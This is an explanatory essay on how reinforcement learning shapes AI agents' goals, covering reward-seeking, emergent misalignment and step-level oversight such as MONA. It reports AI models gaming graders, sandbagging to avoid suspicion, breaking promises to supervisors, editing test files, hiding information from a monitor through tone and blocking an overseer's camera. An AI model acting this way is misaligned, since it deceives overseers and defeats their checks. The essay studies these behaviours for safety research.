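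Researchers call the agent's error goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. This differs from reward hacking because the reward, which the agent received only for getting the coin, had no flaw to exploit.

A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to prevent the error. If the coin is somewhere else in 2 percent of levels, an agent that always runs right still earns 98 percent of the possible reward. If each update uses 32 levels, about half of the updates will include no level that separates the two goals.

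Something similar could happen to the bank's deal team. If every purchase that made the bank bigger also made it more profitable, the team may have come to want either size or profit, and nobody will know which until a deal offers one without the other.

### Early goals that persist

Language models usually go through several stages of training with different aims, so a goal learned in one stage may affect what the model learns in the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with small agents that saw pictures of mazes. Each maze contained a goal object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't reach it.

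The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of those agents on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, to find out what it had learned to value. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never seen, and ran 100 attempts per pair.

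The agents chose consistently, although no reward had depended on choosing between such pairs. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross would tend to prefer other crosses to other red objects.

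Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. The order of the stages could therefore change the goal an agent learned.

A simple calculation shows how all of this can happen. Suppose an agent values an object by adding a value for its colour to a value for its shape, and training on an object raises both values equally until they add up to 2.

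| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red diamond is therefore already worth 1, so the second stage adds only 1 more, split equally between red and diamond. Diamond ends up at 0.5, half the value it would have had without the first stage. The second stage leaves cross at 1, so the agent values a red cross (2.5) more than the red diamond it was last trained to reach (2).

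Brown and Young's own method, latent policy gradients, is a more elaborate version of this idea. It simulates how a few hidden values change during training and accounts for features that agents confuse with each other. It predicted the agents' preferences well with only a few parameters.

The result suggests that later training may not replace an earlier goal if the agent can earn most of the new rewards by pursuing what it already values. Similarly, a banker who spent ten years earning bonuses for cheap deals might still care mainly about price when given a new bonus for buying well-run banks cheaply. However, agents that learn from pictures of mazes differ greatly from language models, which already have many concepts when reinforcement learning begins.

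### Pleasing the grader

An agent that has learned to run right, instead of to reach the coin, will fail when the coin moves. Reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards even against what users or developers want, can be harder to detect. A reward-seeking agent will change its behaviour when the grader changes, so further training may never expose it.

People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates them with four examples, which fit in a table:

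| | Gets reward in an unintended way | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks about what earns reward** | Sees that it could write in the answers that the tests expect, decides this will score well and does it | Sees the same opportunity but expects the grader to catch it, so does the work |
| **Doesn't think about it** | Steers a boat in circles in a racing game because that happened to score points | Solves the coding task |

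The top right-hand case is the hardest to detect, since the agent's work looks exactly like that of an agent with the intended goal.

Some models write such thoughts down. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model worked this out and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite a Claude Mythos model that got the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

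A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record, though. In tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, two saved versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, monitoring of its internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled attempts. Such awareness isn't itself reward-seeking, because it may not affect what the model does.

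### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

To show that a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes too. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because capable models may suspect a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model sided with users because it thought the graders would reward that.

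They therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, as if certain claims about the grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, because a model might have imitated any response they described.

Most of the facts concerned harmless points of programming style: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop at once.

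Their first attempts changed only one party's preference at a time, so the results were ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may have learned to please the grader, or it may assume that users like them too. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an invented EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

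The final method sets the grader $G$ against another party $D$, which can be users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented law. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers feature $f$ and the other party prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. The gap is then +30 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users to the same extent would have a gap of −30, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. If merely reading about comprehensions makes a model use them more, both rates rise by about the same amount and the effect mostly cancels out.

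*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, defines the gap in these terms. For most comparisons it uses the log-odds of each rate, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, instead of the rate $R$ itself, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

### Broken promises in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

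Averaged over all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other party was users, the leadership or the law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other. This is evidence that the later versions hadn't just become better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected every pair. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uneven on the other two.

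They then tried the method on honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts, along with the log-odds calculated from the two rates.

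| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only those attempts might have thought the model was honest. In a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

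The difference between the two copies' rates is more informative than either rate alone. Both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often than that version had before reading the documents, probably because the documents contained so much about honesty. The late version's rate hardly changed when it learned that the grader rewards finishing, which would make sense if it had already learned something similar.

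These results come from one training run of one model. The honesty tests compared only the earliest and latest versions, and most of the tasks were short. An agent that takes 300 actions might reason about its grader more than o3 did, or forget the documents along the way. Højmark and colleagues found that models that could recall facts from the documents when asked didn't always use them in complex tasks.

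### Models with known goals

The method is only useful if it gives the right answer for a model whose goal researchers already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different party, either the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. For example, the copy trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points when the feature was comprehensions.

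On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy slightly favoured the grader, though its gaps had moved towards users. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is therefore stronger evidence than the size of the gap in one version.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided a more independent test. It rewarded two models for any code that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files. After this training, the average gap for comprehensions on short tasks rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi seemed less affected by the training. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may also have less effect on a model from another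 company.

The documents never mentioned editing test files. If a model had learned only to do that, we wouldn't expect it to change how it builds lists, so the larger gaps suggest that at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general about satisfying graders.

### An attempt on Olmo 3

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as a project for a course. Its developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of outcome-based training in which automatic checks decide the reward. The effect did not appear.

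One explanation is that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Olmo 3 had already learned from comparisons between better and worse answers before its reinforcement learning began, and it probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Both results could be right if reward-seeking emerges only after a lot of reinforcement learning, or only in models that know a lot about how developers train them.

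The method may also have missed an effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the measurement worked reliably. They warn that if the method detects nothing in a new model, researchers can't tell whether the model isn't reward-seeking or didn't absorb the documents. The small change in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat, shows how weak the signal can be outside OpenAI's models.

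How the two projects trained on the documents may matter less. Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's parameters, while vigji released adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. But the method had also worked with adapters on gpt-oss-120b.

It would be useful to train a copy of Olmo 3 to cheat and measure it in the same way. If the gap grew in that copy, finding no effect in the ordinary model would be much more informative. For now, the o3 result is better supported because of its size and its checks on models with known goals. The Olmo result is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way will become a reward-seeker.

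### Why varied training may favour the grader

Developers can usually correct a narrow proxy by making training more varied. If they put the coin in different places, running right no longer reliably earns reward. More variety doesn't remove reward-seeking, because doing what the grader rewards earns reward wherever there is a grader.

Several researchers have tried to work out when training will favour such general strategies. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to prevail, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

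The formula given earlier for how a head start grows leads to a similar result. Suppose an agent trains on $N$ types of task, with an equal share of the updates for each. It can succeed on any type by working out what the grader checks, or on one type by using a shortcut that works only there, and all its other attempts fail. If $w_G$ is the share of attempts in which it thinks about the grader and $w_S$ is the share in which it uses the right shortcut, then

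$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_G}{w_S} = \left(w_G - \frac{w_S}{N}\right)(r^* - \bar R),$$

where $r^*$ is the reward for success and $\bar R$ is the average reward. The shortcut's term has an $N$ under it because each shortcut gets practice in only one update out of $N$, while thinking about the grader gets practice in all of them.

Consider an agent that starts out using shortcuts in 20 percent of attempts and thinking about the grader in 1 percent. It ends up relying on shortcuts if there are fewer than 20 types of task, and on thinking about the grader if there are more. If it starts out thinking about the grader in only 0.1 percent of attempts, the threshold rises to 200 types. The number of task types can change the outcome even when the total number of updates stays the same, although a short run may end before either strategy has taken over.

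*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. Like the Price equation in evolutionary biology, the framework describes traits in general. It is meant to test arguments about training that researchers have mostly made in words, and the paper checks it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

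That prediction also fits traits other than reward-seeking. Reading the instructions carefully and wanting to do what the user asked work across environments too. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) describes how a behaviour that earns a high reward strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of other motivations, and how the change carries over to similar tasks. If trying to help the user and trying to please the grader always lead to the same actions, training in varied environments strengthens both, and which one becomes dominant may depend on which was stronger at the start.

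Grading mistakes break the tie. Suppose the grader-pleasing strategy earns 0.02 more on average than the intended one because it also exploits the grader's errors. Under the penalty formula from the section on narrowed search, with $\beta = 0.01$, its share relative to the intended strategy's would become about seven times as large. More varied training with unreliable graders could therefore broaden an agent's abilities while making its goal worse.

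People are less prone to surrogation, or mistaking a measure for the strategy it represents, when they are paid on several measures. An agent with several graders is also less likely to fix on any one measure, but the comparison fails because the agent may learn to find out what each grader rewards.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A learned goal matters most when it affects behaviour that training never rewarded. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that training didn't reward, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage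 code.

One explanation is that rewarding the model for cheating also trained it to act against its developers' wishes, because it had learned that they didn't want it to cheat. Soubki and colleagues suggest that a harmful trait can also spread without any cheating, if it happens to accompany behavior that is rewarded.

Later experiments found some of the same spread in open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters was among the most misaligned. Models told about the cheats in their prompts produced the most extreme examples, but some that learned about them from documents misbehaved more often overall. Olmo can therefore learn to misbehave from rewards, even though vigji's project found no sign that its ordinary training had made it a reward-seeker.

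Meinke sees the same process in a recent incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so the models must have worked out that it would lead to a high score. He thinks models now generally end up as reward-seekers. The incident alone doesn't settle this, because an agent that had learned to finish its task despite any obstacle might have done the same without thinking about a score.

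The most direct of the three ways MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the wider misbehaviour was to stop the model from cheating. Another was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The model may still cheat, but doing so no longer goes against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in other situations.

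The third was to make safety training more varied. Training on ordinary conversations had made the model behave well in conversations but not when it acted as an agent, and training on a wider range of situations helped. But a reward-seeker would improve too, because it would learn that graders check for good behaviour in more places. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence of this from earlier work, in which training against deceptive behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

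## Judging decisions instead of results

An organization that can't trust its results, or can't wait for them, can judge its decisions instead. The example bank's board can read the file on an acquisition in the month the deal closes, and a developer can have someone check an agent's steps before it finishes the task. Whether this beats waiting for the result depends on how much a reviewer can tell from the decision, and on whether the reviewer can ignore the result after learning it.

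### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student rated two versions of this case, several cases apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died.

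Across seven such pairs of cases, the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. They gave both versions the same rating 46 percent of the time, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer from memory. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case, and found a larger gap in ratings.

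| Who decided to operate | Study | Operation succeeded | Patient died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Because a reader might suspect that the physician knew something the case left out, Baron and Hershey also used gambles, where nobody can know more than the odds. A man could take \$200 or an 80 percent chance of \$300, which is worth \$240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the choice to take the safe \$200 lower if the gamble would have paid off.

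Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes shouldn't count, yet their ratings showed the bias too. Most people in the replication thought outcomes should count, rating the idea 4.3 out of 5 on average. The 44 who disagreed still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success.

Outcomes should sometimes count in judging a decision. If the board doesn't know what its managers knew when they bought a bank, a bad result is some evidence that they ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey call relying on the outcome a bias only when the judge already has all the information the decision-maker had.

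### What a review adds to a result

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out when a second source of evidence is worth using in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). In his model, a firm can't see a worker's action $a$. It sees the result $x$ and perhaps another signal $y$, such as a supervisor's report. His informativeness principle is that pay should depend on $y$ whenever $y$ tells the firm something about the action that $x$ doesn't already tell it. The signal is worthless only if

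$$f(x,y \mid a) = g(x \mid a)\,h(y \mid x),$$

which means that once the firm knows the result, the signal no longer depends on the action.

Suppose the bank's careful deals succeed 60 percent of the time and its careless ones 40 percent. A reviewer who reads the file approves 80 percent of the careful deals and 30 percent of the careless ones, and among deals made with equal care, approval is independent of the result. If half of all deals are careful, the probability that a deal was careful is 60 percent if it succeeded, 73 percent if the reviewer approved it, and 80 percent if both happened. If the reviewer approved the deal but it failed, the probability is 64 percent.

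The formula used earlier for two routines implies that the bank would need about 94 results per team to tell a careful team from a careless one, but only about 12 reviews per team. The bank could also get the reviews three years sooner.

Outcome bias can destroy this advantage. If the reviewer learns the result first and approves whatever succeeded, $y$ depends only on $x$ and adds no information. The bank would then pay for a review that repeats what is already in its accounts, so it should collect reviews before the results arrive.

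The principle doesn't settle whether a review is worth its cost. It also assumes that the firm knows how the signal depends on the action, but that relationship can change when people learn what impresses the reviewer.

### Reviewing successes, and refining what a firm already does

An after-event review is a structured discussion of what people did, what happened and why. Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi (2005) tested two versions on soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. After each training day, one group reviewed only its failures and the other reviewed both its failures and its successes. The second group improved more. Before the reviews, soldiers in both groups had richer explanations of their failures than of their successes, which suggests that people rarely ask why something worked.

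A team that reviews only failures will miss mistakes that didn't lead to failure. However, the comparison was a field experiment on existing groups, which may have differed in other ways. Teams also get clear results from navigation within hours, while a bank reviewing a three-year-old acquisition has much less to check its explanations against.

Written procedures turn such lessons into rules, and they were associated with better results among Zollo's less experienced banks. But rules have a drawback elsewhere in the firm. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman (2002) studied process management, the practice of mapping, standardizing and steadily improving a firm's procedures. They followed paint and photography companies for about 20 years and used certifications under the ISO 9000 quality standard to measure how far each had adopted the practice. They also sorted the companies' patents by how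 much they built on knowledge the company had already used. As process management increased, patents that extended familiar knowledge grew both in number and as a share of the total.

Patents capture only part of innovation, and companies that were already turning towards refinement may have been keener to get certified. But the mechanism is plausible, because a reviewer can recognize good work of a kind the firm already knows how to do much more easily than a promising first attempt at something new to it.

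### Process reward models

For language models, the equivalent of a reviewer is often a process reward model, which scores each step of an attempt. To build one, developers divide attempts into steps, such as one line of a solution or one command, and someone labels each step. A model then learns to predict the labels. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which the model produces one score at the last token of each step. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several attempts or as rewards in training.

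The scores for individual actions also have to be combined into one judgment of the whole attempt. Adding them up can reward attempts that are mostly right but still fail, as Emadi notes in *The Critical Horizon* (2026). The example agent with 300 actions would average 297 points out of 300, although only 5 percent of its attempts succeed. Adding also favours long attempts, since each extra harmless action earns a point.

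The early evidence came from mathematics. In a 2022 experiment on grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that outcome-based and process-based feedback led to similar error rates in final answers but different error rates in the reasoning. With their best method, 3.4 percent of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a reasoning error, down from 14 percent for the best earlier result. A year later, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of many solutions to harder problems and trained a model on their labels. When the model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a model trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts this gain at about 8 percent.

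Labels on this scale take a lot of expert work. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an assistant checks regulatory compliance in 12 legal steps, so an expert has to make 12 judgements instead of the one needed for outcome feedback. A judge may sometimes learn to check steps without such labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model trained only to predict whether a solution is right must reveal information about the solution's steps in its written reasoning, provided that it predicts well and the steps largely determine the result. The guarantee is weaker when success depends less on the individual steps, as it does for agents that make mistakes and repair them.

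Labels are harder to define for an agent's steps. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant may have been a sensible thing to try. Many process reward models for agents therefore estimate how likely the task is to succeed after each step. Like the critics described earlier, they learn this from final results, so they don't judge the decision independently of those results.

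In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of whether it is making progress before each action. During part of training, each positive assessment also adds 0.1 to its reward and each negative one subtracts 0.1. The table gives success rates in percent for two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.

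| Model and benchmark | Outcome reward only | With written assessments | With rewarded assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
| 1.7B, WebShop | 32.0 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 83.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| 7B, ScienceWorld | 64.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| 7B, WebShop | 65.6 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

In every row, at least half of the gain came from writing the assessments, which helped the agent choose its next action. Rewarding them helped further, but it could also favor self-praise over success. Success earns 1 point, while an agent that fails after 20 steps and praises itself at each one earns 2. The researchers gave the assessments no weight for the first 40 training steps, while the agent was still learning to judge, and reduced their weight from step 70 so that the final agent's training would depend mainly on the real result.

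### Optimizing one step at a time

Scoring every step doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step includes the rewards that follow it, so training can reinforce an early step because it makes later scores easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting that link. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training credits step $i$ with the sum on the left, and MONA credits it with the one on the right:

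$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\text{versus}\qquad r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is any immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer thinks will work. If an early step would make later cheating possible without the overseer noticing, the reward from cheating never reinforces that step.

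Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same feedback on each step. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on separate, thorough tests.

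In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and made nearly perfect decisions. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

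The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent would earn 0.90 points by pushing in one box in 10 moves, or 1.70 by spending 30 moves to block the camera and push in both boxes. An agent that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box.

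These results come from settings that the researchers built to tempt the agent, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement on the programming problems. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but they don't test it on tasks with hundreds of actions.

MONA also gives up some performance by design, because an agent can't learn an excellent strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. This is a form of the problem Benner and Tushman described. The overseer's approval can be imperfect, but when the researchers added a lot of noise to it in the grid game, the agent succeeded only if it optimized over more than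 one step. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

### When results are enough

Where the results can be trusted, the main argument for step feedback is that agents need fewer attempts to learn from it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this advantage can be modest. Their learner has a fixed set of $n$ recorded attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. It looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then treats them as if they had been observed.

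Total rewards can be enough to infer how the rewards for individual steps differ. Suppose attempts start with A or B, pass through the same situation, and finish with C or D. The total rewards are 2 for AC, 1 for AD, 1 for BC and 0 for BD, so A must be worth one more than B, and C one more than D. Because the shared situation lets each beginning be paired with both endings, an error in either estimated difference would make some of the predicted totals wrong.

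For attempts of $H$ steps, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is, up to a constant, at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)},$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. The coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a situation and how often the data contain it. If $C$ stays moderate, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the horizon, as it does with step feedback.

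Ren and Xie (2026) showed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that outcome labels add exactly one factor of $H$, the number of actions, in the worst case, so the number of attempts needed grows as $H^4$ instead of $H^3$. For 300 actions, even this polynomial factor could mean about 300 times as many attempts.

The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards and that the data cover the relevant situations. Software tasks fit both assumptions poorly. If one mistake ruins the program, the result is closer to a product of step rewards than a sum. Ren and Xie proved that for such tasks, the number of recorded attempts a learner needs may double with each extra step. If a task has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and the choices in the recorded attempts were random, their bound implies that the learner needs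 at least 262,144 attempts to come reasonably close to the best policy. If someone had marked each step right or wrong, a single attempt would be enough.

One could turn pass or fail into a sum by giving the whole reward to the last step, but then the last situation has to include everything the agent did, and coverage fails. In the 20-step example, the best policy takes each correct action twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C$ is 2 if the situation is just the step number, but $2^{20}$, or about a million, if it includes the full history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model's situation is all the text so far, coverage of single steps essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts.

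Letting the agent explore doesn't always help. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method for many problems with summed rewards. It also describes a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, although the same problem is easy with feedback on each step.

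These are worst cases, and a trained agent doesn't choose at random. Even the example software agent sometimes passes, so its results do carry information. Emadi estimates how far back that information reaches. In his model, each step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor $\eta$, and $n$ results allow a learner to judge steps up to about

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

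steps from the end, where $\Delta^2$ measures how clearly a step right before the end affects the result. For a factory with 10,000 test wafers, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the reach is 47 stages, so a 50-stage process needs a checkpoint somewhere in the middle. At $\eta = 0.90$, the reach is 72 and final testing is enough. More data help slowly: at $\eta = 0.90$, doubling the number of wafers adds fewer than seven stages.

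### When the judge is wrong

A reviewer can be mistaken or gamed, just as a test suite can, so judging decisions may only replace a faulty measure with a faulty judge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make a step look good to its overseer. Their method also doesn't stop a cheat that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. They argue that overseers can catch such cheats more easily than ones spread over several steps, which is plausible for short steps but less so if a single step is a thousand lines of code.

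Tying approval to results doesn't solve this. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in a tone that the copy picked up, and the hacking returned. So the overseer in MONA has to judge whether a plan seems good without seeing what happens. This prevents the agent from tampering with the judgement, but it also means that results don't correct the overseer's mistakes.

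When bad actions are rare, many of the actions that even an accurate judge flags are good. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of bad actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones, and an attempt with 300 actions has three bad ones on average. The judge then flags an average of 2.7 bad actions and about 3 good ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Random mistakes mostly average out over many attempts, but training keeps reinforcing a consistent mistake, such as approving any step that mentions careful checking.

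Using both a judge and a test suite helps if they fail in different ways. If the tests accept 30 percent of bad work and the judge accepts 20 percent, both will accept 6 percent of it when their errors are independent, but up to 20 percent when they miss the same faults. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues warn of a similar problem across the field, where the step-level signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what progress looks like. An agent could then improve on both without getting better at its work.

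Developers can test a judge before relying on it. They can plant known errors in finished work and count how many the judge finds, hide the final result from it to prevent outcome bias, or restart the agent from an approved step and see how often the agent succeeds. Zhang argues that step scores are only proxies for an action's effect until someone calibrates them with a method like the third. The bank can use the first two methods to test its deal reviewers.

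### A choice for the 300-action agent

In the earlier example, each of the software agent's actions is 99 percent reliable, and any error ruins the task. With only the final tests, four complete attempts use 1,200 actions and provide a training signal about 18 percent of the time.

Alternatively, a developer could divide the task into ten stages of 30 actions. The agent tries the first stage four times from the same starting point, a reviewer judges each try, and the next stage starts from one that passed. This also takes 1,200 actions. Each try at a stage succeeds 74 percent of the time, so about seven of the ten groups of four contain both successes and failures. Each verdict covers 30 actions instead of 300.

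The length of 30 is a guess that Emadi's formula can help check. With 160 attempts and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, results are informative about actions up to 33 steps back if $\eta$ is 0.90, but up to 345 if it is 0.99. Nobody has measured $\eta$ for this agent, so the developer would have to estimate it by restarting attempts from different points. Checkpoints should be evenly spaced if all stages blur the signal equally, and otherwise closer together where the signal fades fastest.

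The reviewer needs something to judge at each stage. In a bug repair, an early stage could end when the agent has written a test that reproduces the bug, and a later one when it has identified and explained the cause. Suppose the reviewer approves 95 percent of good stages and 20 percent of bad ones. Then about 7 percent of approved stages are bad. About half of the attempts approved at all ten stages still contain an error, so the developer can't drop the final tests.

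How to use those tests depends on how much the developer trusts them. If they are thorough and the agent can't tamper with them, their result can count towards every stage, and the reviewer's weight can fall to zero late in training, as in Wang and colleagues' schedule. On tasks where the agent already passes half the time, the developer doesn't need the reviewer, because 87.5 percent of groups of four attempts contain both passes and failures.

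MONA's method is safer if the agent writes some of the tests or the tests accept many wrong fixes. Each stage is then rewarded only by the reviewer's approval of that stage, and the developer uses the final tests and experts' checks of a sample to find where the reviewer is wrong. The agent will probably never learn an unusual fix that the reviewer would have rejected at action 60, even if it would have worked.

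## How far evidence about firms applies to trained agents

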